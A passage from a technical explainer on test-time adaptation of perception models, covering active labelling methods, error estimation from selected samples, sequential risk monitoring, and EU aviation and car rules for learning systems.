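A third kind of remedy limits how far the weights can move. EATA, a method from Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues (2022), adds a penalty to the entropy loss:

*β Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²*

Here *θᵢ⁰* is the original value of weight *i*, *ωᵢ* measures how much that weight mattered for the original task, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. In Gui and colleagues' test, the penalty preserved performance on photographs, and EATA still recognised 98.6% of them after adapting to the other styles. But the penalty didn't help the model learn sketches, on which EATA scored 48.2%, below the 54.6% from recomputing the batch statistics alone.

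Results on ImageNet-C give stronger evidence for filtering the training images. ETA, which is EATA without the penalty, skips uncertain images and near-duplicates. Its error without resets was 56.9%, 14 points lower than Tent's, and it used no labels either. Sarkar and colleagues skipped only the most uncertain 1% of images, and accuracy rose by no more than 0.06 percentage points on four datasets.

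A common threshold is 0.4 times the highest possible entropy. For a choice between a person and a shadow, the model then trains only on patches whose probability of being a person is below about 0.08 or above 0.92. This filter would have saved the four pedestrians above, at least at first, because the update would have ignored all 64 patches. But the person in the dark coat would still be missed, because the detectors gave that patch a probability of 0.02. The patch passes the filter, and training lowers the probability further.

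### Adding a few true labels

Only information from outside the model can correct a confident error. In active test-time adaptation, a person or a better model therefore supplies a few true labels on request while the model adapts. Gui and colleagues introduced this method, along with a theoretical argument for it and an algorithm called SimATTA.

Suppose the training data mix old and new conditions. The old data make up a share *λ* of the mixture and have a weight *w* in the loss. Gui and colleagues bound how much worse the trained classifier can be, under the new conditions, than the best classifier of its kind:

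*excess error ≤ w A + B √(w²/λ + (1 − w)²/(1 − λ))*

*A* grows with the difference between old and new conditions, and *B* shrinks as the amount of data grows. If *w* equals *λ*, the square root is 1 and the bound is *wA + B*. A model trained only on old data has *w* = 1 and a bound of *A + B*, and 10% new labels lower the bound to *0.9A + B*. Gui and colleagues prove that for any share of new labels, some choice of *w* gives a lower bound than using no new labels.

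A lower ceiling on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, and the theorem covers the average error over all images, not the error on any particular one. It deals with two-class problems and assumes that the amount of data is at least comparable to the model's complexity, which is rarely true for large networks. Gui and colleagues suggest that the theory still fits their experiments because fine-tuning resembles training a much simpler model.

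The bound for the old conditions is *(1 − w)A + B*, so every bit of weight given to new labels loosens it. This is the forgetting problem again, and SimATTA's answer is to let the frozen model supply labels as well. It works as follows:

1. The frozen model looks at each new image. If its prediction has low entropy, the image enters the training set with that prediction as its label.
2. Among the images on which the adapting model is uncertain, the algorithm groups similar ones together. When a group contains no earlier labelled image, a person labels the one nearest its centre.
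3. The adapting model trains on both sets, weighted roughly by their sizes.

Images for which the frozen model's predictions have low entropy tend to resemble its training data, so they can substitute for the old dataset. Gui and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a model on either 300 low-entropy images or 300 high-entropy images. After training on low-entropy images, the loss was 0.06 on the original image style and 1.88 on the new styles. After training on high-entropy images, it was 0.85 on the original style and 0.77 on the new ones.

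On PACS, SimATTA used fewer than 300 labels for the roughly 8,300 pictures in the three new styles. The table gives the accuracy after each method had adapted to all of them:

| Method | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 99.7% | 59.4% | 28.0% | 42.9% |
| New batch statistics only | 98.7% | 68.1% | 64.9% | 54.6% |
| Tent, one update per batch | 97.6% | 66.9% | 64.1% | 42.6% |
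| SimATTA, under 300 labels | 98.8% | 84.5% | 82.3% | 81.5% |

With a budget of up to 500 labels, accuracy rose further to 88.3% on paintings, but by only one or two points on cartoons and sketches. Overall, these are large improvements for a modest number of labels, but a robot has to act on each image as it arrives, before later labels come in. When each image was scored on arrival, accuracy with under 300 labels was 76.9% on paintings, 70.9% on cartoons and 75.4% on sketches.

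SimATTA's safeguard against forgetting can preserve the module's old errors along with its old skills. If the frozen daylight model confidently classifies the person in the dark coat as a shadow at dusk, step 1 adds that error to the training set, and step 2 never sends the image to a human annotator. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that training on wrong low-entropy predictions may reinforce them, and suggest using some labels to correct such images.

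### One label for 64 images

SimATTA requests many labels over a long stream. Wang and Ding's method, EATTA, requests at most one per batch of 64 images. It adds slight random noise to each image's features and picks the image whose prediction changes most. It doesn't pick the image with the highest entropy, because the model gets only one training step from each label, which isn't enough to learn a very hard case. EATTA also favours classes that have not had a label recently.

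In a comparison on ImageNet-C, labelling the most uncertain image gave an average error of 61.6%, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 53.8% for EATTA's rule. An acquisition function that works well when engineers retrain a model on thousands of images can therefore do worse than random selection when each label has to be useful immediately.

A single labelled image can also have too much influence on an update. The model's prediction for it is often wrong, which produces a large gradient, while the unlabelled images are ones the model is already sure of, so their gradient is small. EATTA weights the two losses so that both have the same influence. If the labelled image's gradient is nine times as large, its loss gets a weight of 0.2 and the other loss a weight of 1.8. This balancing alone reduced the error by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the noise-based choice of image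 alone.

### When to ask

Huzaifa and colleagues go further and leave most batches without a label if the budget is tight. Their method, WISE-ATTA, counts how many images in each batch have a confident prediction and asks for a label when the count is high compared with the last 250 batches. How high it has to be depends on the labels already used. If the operator wants to label a share *r* of the batches and the model has used *u* labels by batch *t*, it aims for the top share

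*r + (r t − u) / 50*

With *r* at 0.5 and 60 labels used after 100 batches, the share drops to 0.3, so only the most promising 30% of batches qualify. Within a chosen batch, the method requests a label for the image on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing copy. This assumes that labels help most where the model's predictions are still changing.

The table compares average errors on ImageNet-C. Figures for the unadapted network come from Wang and Ding, and the others from Huzaifa and colleagues. The last column applies each labelling rate to a robot that records ten images a second.

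| Method | Labels per batch of 64 | Error without resets | Error with resets | Labels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 0 |
| Tent | 0 | 70.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% | 52.0% | 0 |
| SimATTA, with 300 stored images | 3 | 54.8% | 54.1% | 1,688 |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6% | 52.7% | 563 |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% | 51.6% | 563 |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% | 52.3% | 281 |

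Only the last of the methods that use labels fits the delivery robot's budget of 360 an hour. The lead over EATTA is uncertain, because Wang and Ding reported an error of 53.8% for EATTA, their own method, while Huzaifa and colleagues measured 54.6%. ETA, with well-timed resets and no labels, did better than every method in the table except WISE-ATTA with one label per batch. On this kind of damage, good filtering and well-timed resets help about as much as labels. On PACS, how much labels help depends on the test. When Gui and colleagues started from photographs, no method without labels came close to SimATTA's accuracy after adapting to all three new styles. But in tests by Wang and Ding that also started from photographs, Tent with resets nearly matched SimATTA on sketches, with 75.4% against 75.5%. When they started from paintings instead, ETA without resets had a slightly higher average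 accuracy than SimATTA, 80.8% against 80.1%.

Having some labels reduced error far more than choosing when to request them. On the sketches, one label for every five batches cut the transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. At one label for every two batches, without resets, the error was only slightly lower when WISE-ATTA chose the batches (54.2%) than when the labels were evenly spaced (54.9%).

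The timing rule might even be harmful at dusk. It favours batches with many confident predictions, on the grounds that a label then supports an adaptation that is going well. In these tests every batch came from the changed conditions, but on a street the rule would tend to request labels under a bright shop front rather than in the dark. It also can't save labels for later. If it falls more than one label behind its schedule, it must request one at the next batch, however unpromising. A robot that sets out at sunset would therefore have no labels in reserve when the street gets dark.

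With one label for every five batches, Huzaifa and colleagues found that skipping the updates on all batches without a label raised the average error from 55.7% to 55.8%. An operator with a steady supply of labels could therefore skip most of the unsupervised updates, which cause most of the failures described above, while losing almost no accuracy.

### What the image benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests deliver each label instantly. Huzaifa and colleagues also tried late labels, at one label for every two batches, and the results for the transformer on sketches were alarming:

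| Delay in batches | Delay at ten images a second | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 58.0% |
| 50 | 5 minutes | 67.9% |
| 100 | 11 minutes | 71.9% |
| 200 | 21 minutes | 93.0% |

Without any labels the error was 66.8%, so labels that came five minutes late were slightly worse than none. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that a label can do harm once the model has drifted far from its state when the label was requested. ResNet-50 was much less sensitive to the delay, and its error on the same sketches rose only from 64.6% to 66.2%. A human annotator working through a queue of images from many robots could easily take 20 minutes to return a label. It is safer to collect the labels, leave the module unchanged in the meantime and train a new version from the frozen model later.

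The benchmarks also supply the same images whatever the model predicts, whereas the delivery robot's predictions affect what it sees next. Suppose the robot correctly stops for a woman who is waiting to cross. Because it has stopped, it records the same view ten times a second. The batch statistics adjust to her, and she begins to look like background. After a few seconds the module no longer detects her, and the planner starts the robot moving. A simple precaution is to suspend adaptation whenever the robot is stationary, although a similar error could occur when it moves slowly behind someone walking.

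Average error also doesn't show which errors an update adds. The best result on ImageNet-C is still an error rate above 50%, and that rate counts a confusion between two breeds of dog the same as any other mistake. Suppose that, out of 1,000 objects, an evening's adaptation corrects the module's errors on 30 bins and bollards but makes it newly mistake five people for shadows. The error rate falls by 2.5 percentage points, so an operator who watches only that figure would keep the update.

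## Judging the updated model

After an update, an operator may have several hundred newly labelled dusk images on which to test the module. The error rate on these images can be far from the error rate on the street, because the acquisition function selected images the module was uncertain about.

### Errors in a chosen sample

A module that gets 30% of hard dusk frames and 0.5% of easy ones wrong has a true error rate of about 2% if 5% of dusk frames are hard (0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5%). But if the robot selects 80 hard frames and 20 easy ones, the annotators will find about 24 errors, which suggests an error rate of 24%. If the next batch has 60 hard frames and 40 easy ones, the apparent error rate falls to 18%, which could look like progress even though the module hasn't changed.

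Importance weighting corrects for the selection. If *ℓₘ* is 1 when the module gets frame *m* wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *M* labelled frames is

*R̂ = (1/M) Σₘ [p(xₘ) / q(xₘ)] ℓₘ*

where *p* is how often such a frame occurs in operation and *q* is how often the robot selects one. Each hard frame gets a weight of 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 and each easy frame a weight of 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, so one error on an easy frame counts as much as 76 on hard ones.

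Over many samples, the weighted estimate averages the correct 2%. But in any one sample, the model has a 90% chance of making no errors on the 20 easy frames, and the estimate is then about 1.5%. A single error on those frames raises it to about 6.3%. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.4 points for 100 frames drawn at random. It would be lowest, at 0.9 points, with about 25 hard frames and 75 easy ones. A good training sample can therefore give a poor estimate of the error rate, even after reweighting.

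The formula also assumes that the robot could draw the same frame twice, but in practice it draws from a stored pool and doesn't put frames back. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that the plain weights then give the wrong answer even on average. For example, a pool might hold four frames, one of which the module gets wrong, and an annotator might label all four in random order. The chance of picking any given remaining frame rises from 1/4 to 1 as the pool shrinks, so the weights for successive picks are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The estimate averages 15.6%, although the annotator has seen every frame and the true rate is 25%. It is too low because each weighted pick accounts only for the errors still in the pool and leaves out those already found.

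One correction by Farquhar and colleagues adds the errors already found to each later pick's estimate. Their improved version, which usually varies less between samples, gives the *m*th of *M* labelled frames from a pool of *N* the weight

*vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1]*

where *qₘ* is now the probability with which the robot picked that frame from those remaining. When the robot picks at random, every weight is 1, and the same is true when it labels the whole pool. The correction matters less when the robot labels only a small share of its frames. With 360 labels from 36,000 frames, in the same mix of hard and easy, the plain weights would put the error rate at about 1.9% instead of 2.0%.

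Both corrections require every frame in the pool to have some chance of selection. If the robot never labels frames on which its four detectors agree, errors such as missing the pedestrian in the dark coat never enter the estimate, and no weighting can restore them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking frames uniformly at random some of the time. The delivery robot could do this by reserving a tenth of its labels for random frames, which would also keep the weights below about 10. Even then, one error with a weight of 10 among 360 labels would move the estimate by 2.8 percentage points.

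The labels must also be independent of the model under test. Images selected and labelled on Tuesday can be used to test the module that was running on Tuesday, but not the one trained on them, because a network fits its training images better than new ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two biases usually oppose each other, with selection making the error rate look too high and training on the same images making it look too low. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the biases were of similar size and partly cancelled, so an uncorrected error rate can look plausible by accident. They also found that using the weights during training slightly harmed some networks, but they see little downside to using them for testing.

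### Choosing frames for a test

An operator can also choose frames to measure the error rate. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) pick each frame with probability proportional to its expected loss, then apply the improved weights. If the expected losses were exactly right, a single label would give the correct average loss for the pool. The losses aren't known in advance, so a second model has to estimate them.

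Frames that are useful for testing are often poor for learning. The detectors can learn nothing from the shape behind frosted glass in the earlier example, but they will keep getting half of such frames wrong, and the error rate should include those errors. Consistent with this, mutual information worked less well than plain entropy in one of Kossen and colleagues' tests.

The module under test shouldn't be the only model used to choose test images. When Kossen and colleagues trained a network on just 250 clothing images, choosing test images by that network's own entropy gave worse estimates of its performance than choosing at random. Choosing them with a random forest, a quite different kind of model that makes different mistakes, gave the best estimates. In larger experiments, they used an ensemble of networks and needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection to reach the same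 precision on the simpler image sets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

The ensemble also flagged most of the confident errors whose loss the original network had underestimated by orders of magnitude. This is encouraging for the dark coat case, but in these experiments the training and test images came from the same source, unlike the robot's daylight and dusk images.

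### A random audit

A simpler check is to label randomly drawn frames and use them only for testing. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent frames is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 frames, this chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds 0.1%. If an audit of 3,000 frames finds no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

This standard is hard to meet. A module with a true error rate of 0.05% has a 22% chance of completing the audit without an error, and one error raises the upper limit to 0.16%. At 36 random labels an hour, the audit also takes 83 hours of operation at dusk.

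Sampling frames faster doesn't help if the frames aren't independent. Three thousand consecutive frames cover five minutes and perhaps forty people. If the module either detects a person in every frame or misses them in every frame, the audit amounts to forty tests, and finding no errors supports only an error rate below about 7%. The audit also applies to only one version of the module, and a module that updates itself every 64 images would go through 47 versions in 3,000 frames.

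Comparing two versions takes far fewer labels. If the new version and the frozen one give the same answer on a frame, they are both right or both wrong, so the frame doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. In the earlier example, an update corrected 30 errors on bins and bollards but newly mistook five people for shadows. The two versions disagree on only 35 of the 1,000 objects, and labelling those 35 is enough to find both the gain and the harm. The operator can collect the disagreements by running the new version in the background, without control of the robot. But if both versions miss the person in the dark coat, the comparison won't reveal it.

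### Tests that allow constant checking

An operator who checks the module every evening will eventually see a bad result by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 evenings is 79%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this with a lower bound on the error rate that holds at every step at once. A simple way to build such a bound is to split the permitted chance of error *δ* over time, allowing *δ*/(*t*(*t* + 1)) at step *t*, so that the total never exceeds *δ* however long the test runs. This makes the margin wider. After 1,000 labels with *δ* at 5%, a standard formula gives a margin of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a test that the operator performs only once. Podkopaev and Ramdas use more efficient bounds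 that take the variance of the losses into account.

Their test tracks the running risk, which is the average expected loss up to step *t*:

*R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t*

It raises an alarm when

*Lₜ > U₀ + ε*

where *Lₜ* is the lower bound on the running risk, *U₀* is an upper bound on the risk under the original conditions, and *ε* is the increase that the operator tolerates. As long as the running risk never exceeds the original risk by more than *ε*, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most *δ*, however often anyone looks. The proof requires losses within fixed limits and independent data, but makes no assumption about how conditions change. A shift that leaves the error rate alone therefore shouldn't trigger an alarm, which suits a robot that sees new streets every week.

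A running average can be slow to respond to a rise in errors. If the module's error rate was 2% over 10,000 labelled frames and then jumps to 30%, the average takes almost 2,200 more labels to pass 7%, or 60 hours at 36 labels an hour. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and reacting to whichever raises an alarm first, so that a long good record doesn't hide a recent failure. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a related method and finds that the smaller the increase in risk, the longer the expected delay in detecting it.

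Labels from another model can shorten the wait. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a few true labels. Suppose a larger detector in the operator's office labels 3,600 frames, and the robot's module disagrees with it on 1.5% of them. On another 360 frames, the module's error rate is 2.5% by human labels and 1.7% by the larger detector's. The 0.8-point difference estimates the larger detector's bias, so the corrected error rate is 2.3%. The guarantee against false alarms holds however inaccurate the larger detector is. An inaccurate detector only makes the estimate noisier, and a setting in the method can reduce its influence.

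### Monitoring without labels

Schirmer and colleagues address the harder case in which the model keeps adapting and no labels arrive at all. They compare the running risk of the adapted models *p₁*, …, *pₜ* with the risk of the frozen model *p₀* under the original conditions:

*H₀: R̄ₜ(p₁, …, pₜ) ≤ R₀(p₀) + ε for every t*

*H₁: R̄ₜ(p₁, …, pₜ) > R₀(p₀) + ε for at least one t*

Without labels, the monitor has to infer errors from a loss proxy, a quantity that tends to be high when the prediction is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues mainly use one minus the probability the model assigns to the class it predicts. A prediction counts as uncertain when this value exceeds a threshold.

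The error rate equals the share of uncertain predictions, minus those that are uncertain but correct, plus those that are confident but wrong. The monitor can observe only the share of uncertain predictions. In place of the unknown correction it subtracts the share of uncertain but correct predictions on labelled images from the original conditions. The alarm goes off when a lower confidence bound on the result exceeds *U₀ + ε*. The result is a valid lower bound on the error rate if, on average over time,

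*uncertain but correct now ≤ uncertain but correct originally + confident but wrong now*

For example, suppose the module has an error rate of 8% by day, and 6% of its predictions are uncertain but correct. If 25% of its predictions at dusk are uncertain, the monitor calculates an error rate of at least 19% (25% minus 6%). Ignoring statistical margins, a tolerance of five points puts the threshold at 13%, so the monitor raises an alarm. But the module may only have become less confident. If 15% of its predictions at dusk are uncertain but correct and another 2% are confident but wrong, the true error rate is 12% and the alarm is false.

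The assumption protects only against false alarms. Confident errors add to its right-hand side, so they make it easier to satisfy, but the monitor can't detect them. A module that confidently misses every dark coat would satisfy the assumption and might never set off the alarm.

In tests with noisy images, satellite pictures and old school portraits, the label-free alarm closely followed one that used true labels. Under severe noise, it went off in fewer than 25 steps with every adaptation method tried. It stayed silent on ordinary images and on the satellite pictures, where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues set the permitted chance of a false alarm at 20%. When they made the adaptation method Tent collapse by giving it a very high learning rate, the alarm detected the failure shortly afterwards.

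The assumption held in most of their tests, with slight violations early in some runs and a lasting one for an unadapted model under severe noise. But checking it requires labels from the new conditions, which the method is meant to work without, and Zhang and colleagues criticise label-free monitors for this reason. The proxy must also suit the adaptation method. For methods that adapt only the last layer, class probabilities separated right from wrong predictions so poorly that the alarm failed under severe shifts. Distance from the features typical of a class worked better. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may still be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, as it does for a robot among pedestrians.

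### A monitor that shares its errors with the learner

If labels do arrive, it seems efficient to use them both to update the model and to monitor it. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests this arrangement on time-series forecasting. Three frozen models predicted the next 96 values of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar series. A small adapter adjusted each forecast, learning from its errors as the true values came in, and a monitor tracked the same errors.

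The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that each new error score will rank unusually high among the earlier ones. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With an alarm at 20, 60 runs without any change should therefore produce no more than about three false alarms on average.

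Han and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which nothing changed. In one version, each forecast received fresh labels. In the other, labels overlapped as they do in practice, because a 96-step forecast and one made a step later share 95 of their 96 true values.

| Adapter | Labels | Runs with a false alarm, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the true values | Fresh | 2 or 3 |
| Fixed at the true values | Overlapping | 58 or 59 |
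| Learning | Fresh | 1 or 2 |
| Learning | Overlapping | 54 or 55 |

The counts vary slightly with the monitor's random tie-breaking. One unusually large value stays in 96 successive labels, so the error score remains high and the monitor keeps winning its bets. Using only every 96th label restored the guarantee for the fixed adapter.

On the real series, even the frozen models' errors set off the alarm, because forecast errors there depend on one another even without adaptation. So the overlap is enough to cause false alarms, but it isn't the only cause. False alarms also did damage, because the full response to an alarm could make the forecasts diverge. In 450 runs where labels arrived immediately, most with deliberately corrupted labels, this happened 60 times. Removing one part of the response, a reset that made the adapter much less certain of what it had learned, reduced the number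 to one.

Adaptation itself often made forecasts worse. The adapter beat the frozen model in 12 of 15 comparisons when it received labels immediately, which a real forecaster can't do because the values lie in the future. Under two realistic label schedules, it lost in 29 of 30 comparisons, and its median error was 34% higher than the frozen model's under one schedule and 60% higher under the other. But another adapter, ORCA, improved on the frozen model in all 12 of Han and colleagues' comparisons outside the weather data.

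The adapter also adjusted to lasting changes within 96 steps, which kept its own monitor from detecting them. A detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of the 45 runs where Han and colleagues introduced such a change, and in none of the 45 matching runs without it. The same detector never raised an alarm when it monitored the adapter's errors.

These figures don't apply directly to cameras, but camera data overlaps in a similar way. If a robot measures its distance to a bollard from close up and uses the result to label 50 earlier images, all 50 labels depend on one measurement. If its wheels slipped by 10 cm on the way, every label is wrong. Successive video frames also share most of their content. Keeping one frame per encounter would reduce the dependence, much as using every 96th label did, though people on the same street would still be seen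 in the same light. Keeping the frozen model running as a reference would probably work for cameras too, but it requires extra computation. Its errors can show that conditions have changed, but the operator still needs the updated module's errors to tell whether the update helped.

### Rare errors that matter most

All these tests track averages, which can hide the errors most likely to hurt someone. Suppose a person is within two metres in 1% of frames and the module misses 5% of these people. These misses add only 0.05 percentage points to its error rate. If an update doubles them, an overall error rate of 2.00% rises to 2.05%, a change far too small for any of the monitors above to detect.

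Giving dangerous errors more weight makes the increase visible in principle. If a missed person counts as 1 and every other error as 0.01, the same update raises the weighted risk by 72%. But the weights add no data, and a random audit of 3,000 frames contains only about 30 with a person that close. On average, the module would miss 1.5 of these before the update and 3 after it, a difference too small to detect reliably. If the audit shows no misses, it supports only the conclusion that the miss rate is below about 10%.

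The operator therefore needs a separate audit for close encounters. A parked robot with a second sensor could record 3,000 passers-by in 50 hours at a spot where one person a minute comes within two metres. If the module missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.1%. Even that may be too high for a large fleet. At that rate, a fleet that makes 1,000 rounds a day, with 50 close encounters on each, would fail to detect 50 people a day, although most such misses wouldn't end in a collision. The second sensor also has to detect the people whom the module misses, or the audit won't count those misses.

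### Updating the monitor

The monitor may need updating as well. Tent makes a model more confident over time, so a threshold that suited the frozen model soon counts almost every prediction as confident. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each adapted model on the same 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions and choose the threshold that best separates its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

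This recalibration probably explains how the monitor detected the collapse. A model that gives every image the same label also fails on the labelled images, so the best threshold is one that marks nearly every prediction as a likely error. The delivery robot's labelled images would show daylight, so if an update harmed the module only at dusk, the module would still do well on those images and recalibration would not reveal the damage.

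Recalibrating a monitor on recent, unlabelled data can hide a decline in the module's performance. If the operator sets the alarm threshold each week so that 1% of the past week's frames would have raised an alarm, about 1% will raise one the following week too, however bad the module has become. The data used to set the threshold has to stay fixed, or change only when new labels justify it.

A monitor's own learning can also cause false alarms. In a simulation where nothing changed, Han and colleagues had their monitor learn the typical size, or scale, of the forecast errors. With the standard warm-up and starting values, every version that learned the scale raised false alarms in all 60 runs, while versions with a fixed scale did so in only one to three. The learned scale started too high and came down gradually, so each new error looked slightly larger than the ones before, and the monitor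 flagged this as a change in the data. A longer warm-up removed the false alarms. On the real series, fixing the scale made no difference, because the errors were dependent for other reasons.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their monitor keeps its guarantee even if it adjusts how much it relies on the cheap labels at every step, provided each adjustment uses only data from earlier steps. An operator who lowers the tolerance after seeing tonight's errors breaks this kind of rule. Restarting the test after each change is safe, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is at most 5% per restart, 20 restarts would produce up to one false alarm on average.

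An update can also change the runtime monitor unintentionally. A monitor that compares the network's features with those of the training images depends on the network's weights, which the update alters. Basing the monitor on the frozen model's features avoids this, but the monitor will then keep raising alarms at dusk even after the module has learned to handle dusk. If the operator replaces the monitor instead, the old and new versions can run side by side for a while, and people can label the frames on which only one raises an alarm.

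## What operators and regulators allow

Most operators don't let a perception module change on the road, so they never have to judge one that keeps changing. Their vehicles collect data, engineers retrain the module centrally, and every vehicle runs the same fixed version until the next release. The rules for aircraft and cars largely assume this arrangement.

### From a recorded event to a new release

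*Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) describes the cycle for the car industry. A fleet of vehicles records data, and experts label part of it. Engineers split the labelled images at random into three sets, one to train the module, one to tune its design and one to estimate how well it will perform in use. That estimate holds only while road conditions resemble those in the recordings, and eventually they won't. The operator therefore keeps looking for errors and unfamiliar objects after release, and the new recordings start the next cycle.

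Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at Tesla, described one such cycle in detail in a 2021 conference talk. Tesla wanted to estimate the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone, without radar. Its engineers wrote 221 triggers, which are rules for when a customer's car should save a clip. One fired when camera and radar readings didn't match, another when a detection flickered on and off. Software at the office then labelled the clips, and people checked the results. It could use later frames to work out where a vehicle had been earlier, which the car can't do while driving. Tesla trained a network on the clips, ran it silently in customers' cars to find its mistakes, and repeated this seven times. The resulting dataset had a million ten-second clips.

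The radar trigger can catch confident errors because it doesn't depend on how certain the camera network is. A delivery robot with a single camera has no such check.

The silent runs are known as shadow testing. The new module receives every image, but its output is only logged while the old module drives. Its mistakes put nobody at risk, and people only need to label the frames on which the two versions disagree. However, the old module's driving still determines what the camera sees. Suppose the new module mistakes a shadow for a child in a single frame. The log shows one wrong frame because the old module drove on. If the new module had been in control, it would have braked, and it might have kept detecting a child for as long as the robot stood there.

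The last step is a staged release, in which a few robots get the new version first. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100 makes ten rounds a day, and five of them run the new version for a week. If the new version causes a near-collision once in 100 rounds, the chance of seeing at least one in that week's 350 rounds is 97%. If it causes an injury once in 10,000 rounds, the chance of seeing one is only 3.4%. In a second week with 25 robots, that chance rises to 16%. Staging limits how many people a bad release can affect, but it will probably miss rare harms.

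### What central retraining leaves unsolved

The central cycle avoids many of the failures of test-time adaptation. A raindrop on one lens can't change the module, and labels can arrive late without doing damage. Engineers can test a version trained on dusk images against daylight images before any robot relies on it, and they can return the whole fleet to the previous version if the new one fails. But gathering the data is no safer, because the vehicles depend on the old module while they collect it.

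The cycle is also slow. If a robot operator needs two weeks to collect images, a week each for labelling, training and shadow testing, and two weeks for a staged release, a fault found in early October is fixed in late November. The images collected in October may not show the winter coats that people are wearing by then.

Operators can move faster in an emergency. According to Waymo's account of its first recall, one of its driverless cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle on 11 December 2023. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The cars had mispredicted how the pickup would move. This is more a fault in prediction than in perception, but the same process would correct either. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January. The second collision shows another weakness of identical modules, since they all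 make the same mistake until somebody corrects it.

A central release can also fail to fix the problem. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses after the company had updated its software to prevent this.

### Aircraft

Aviation has the clearest limits. The March 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that learn offline and are "frozen" at the time of approval. Aviation grades components from A to E in decreasing order of the harm a failure could cause, and EASA will at first accept no machine learning in grades A or B. For models that learn without labels, it will accept only grade D.

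The 2024 guidance isn't binding, but EASA's plan for writing formal rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, starts from it. EASA proposed the first of those rules in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposal, EASA says it does not permit learning during operation in certified environments "at this stage". Engineers have to train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process, while operators monitor performance in service. A second proposal will connect these requirements to existing aviation rules.

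In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition of its guidance for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. This doesn't in itself allow learning in flight, because engineers can finish reinforcement learning before they apply for approval. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance and drifting data after deployment.

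Industry is writing a matching standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. It also focuses initially on supervised learning done offline. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to a meeting of the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the publication target. But EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its June 2026 annual report. EUROCAE's work programme gives a target date of June 2027 for a companion study of reinforcement learning.

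### Cars and the EU AI Act

The rules for cars deal with software releases more than with learning. UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to new cars, requires a manufacturer to check before each software update whether it affects anything the authorities approved and, if it does, to go back to them. If an installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. Weights that a car adjusts by itself don't arrive in a package, so the manufacturer has no moment to make the check. For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 also requires manufacturers to have a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life and to report safety problems in service.

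Two international standards cover the engineering. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to make out a pedestrian at dusk. It classifies situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and calls for manufacturers to keep looking for unknown hazards after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends road-vehicle safety engineering to AI, including the data and the monitoring of systems in use. Both suit systems updated in periodic releases better than a module that changes every few seconds.

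The EU AI Act is more open to continued learning. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The adapting robot that stopped for a waiting woman, and then learned to treat her as background, was in such a loop. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a learning system if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.

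These provisions don't directly apply to most vehicles and aircraft. The Act lists cars and certified drones separately, and only a few of its articles apply to them. Articles 107 to 109 require the Commission to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes rules for motor vehicles and aviation. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to that section. The duty on feedback loops is in Section 2, so it can apply to aircraft through those rules. The exemption for planned changes is in Section 5, so the Commission doesn't have to include it. For now the duty has little effect in aviation, because EASA doesn't allow the learning that would create such loops.

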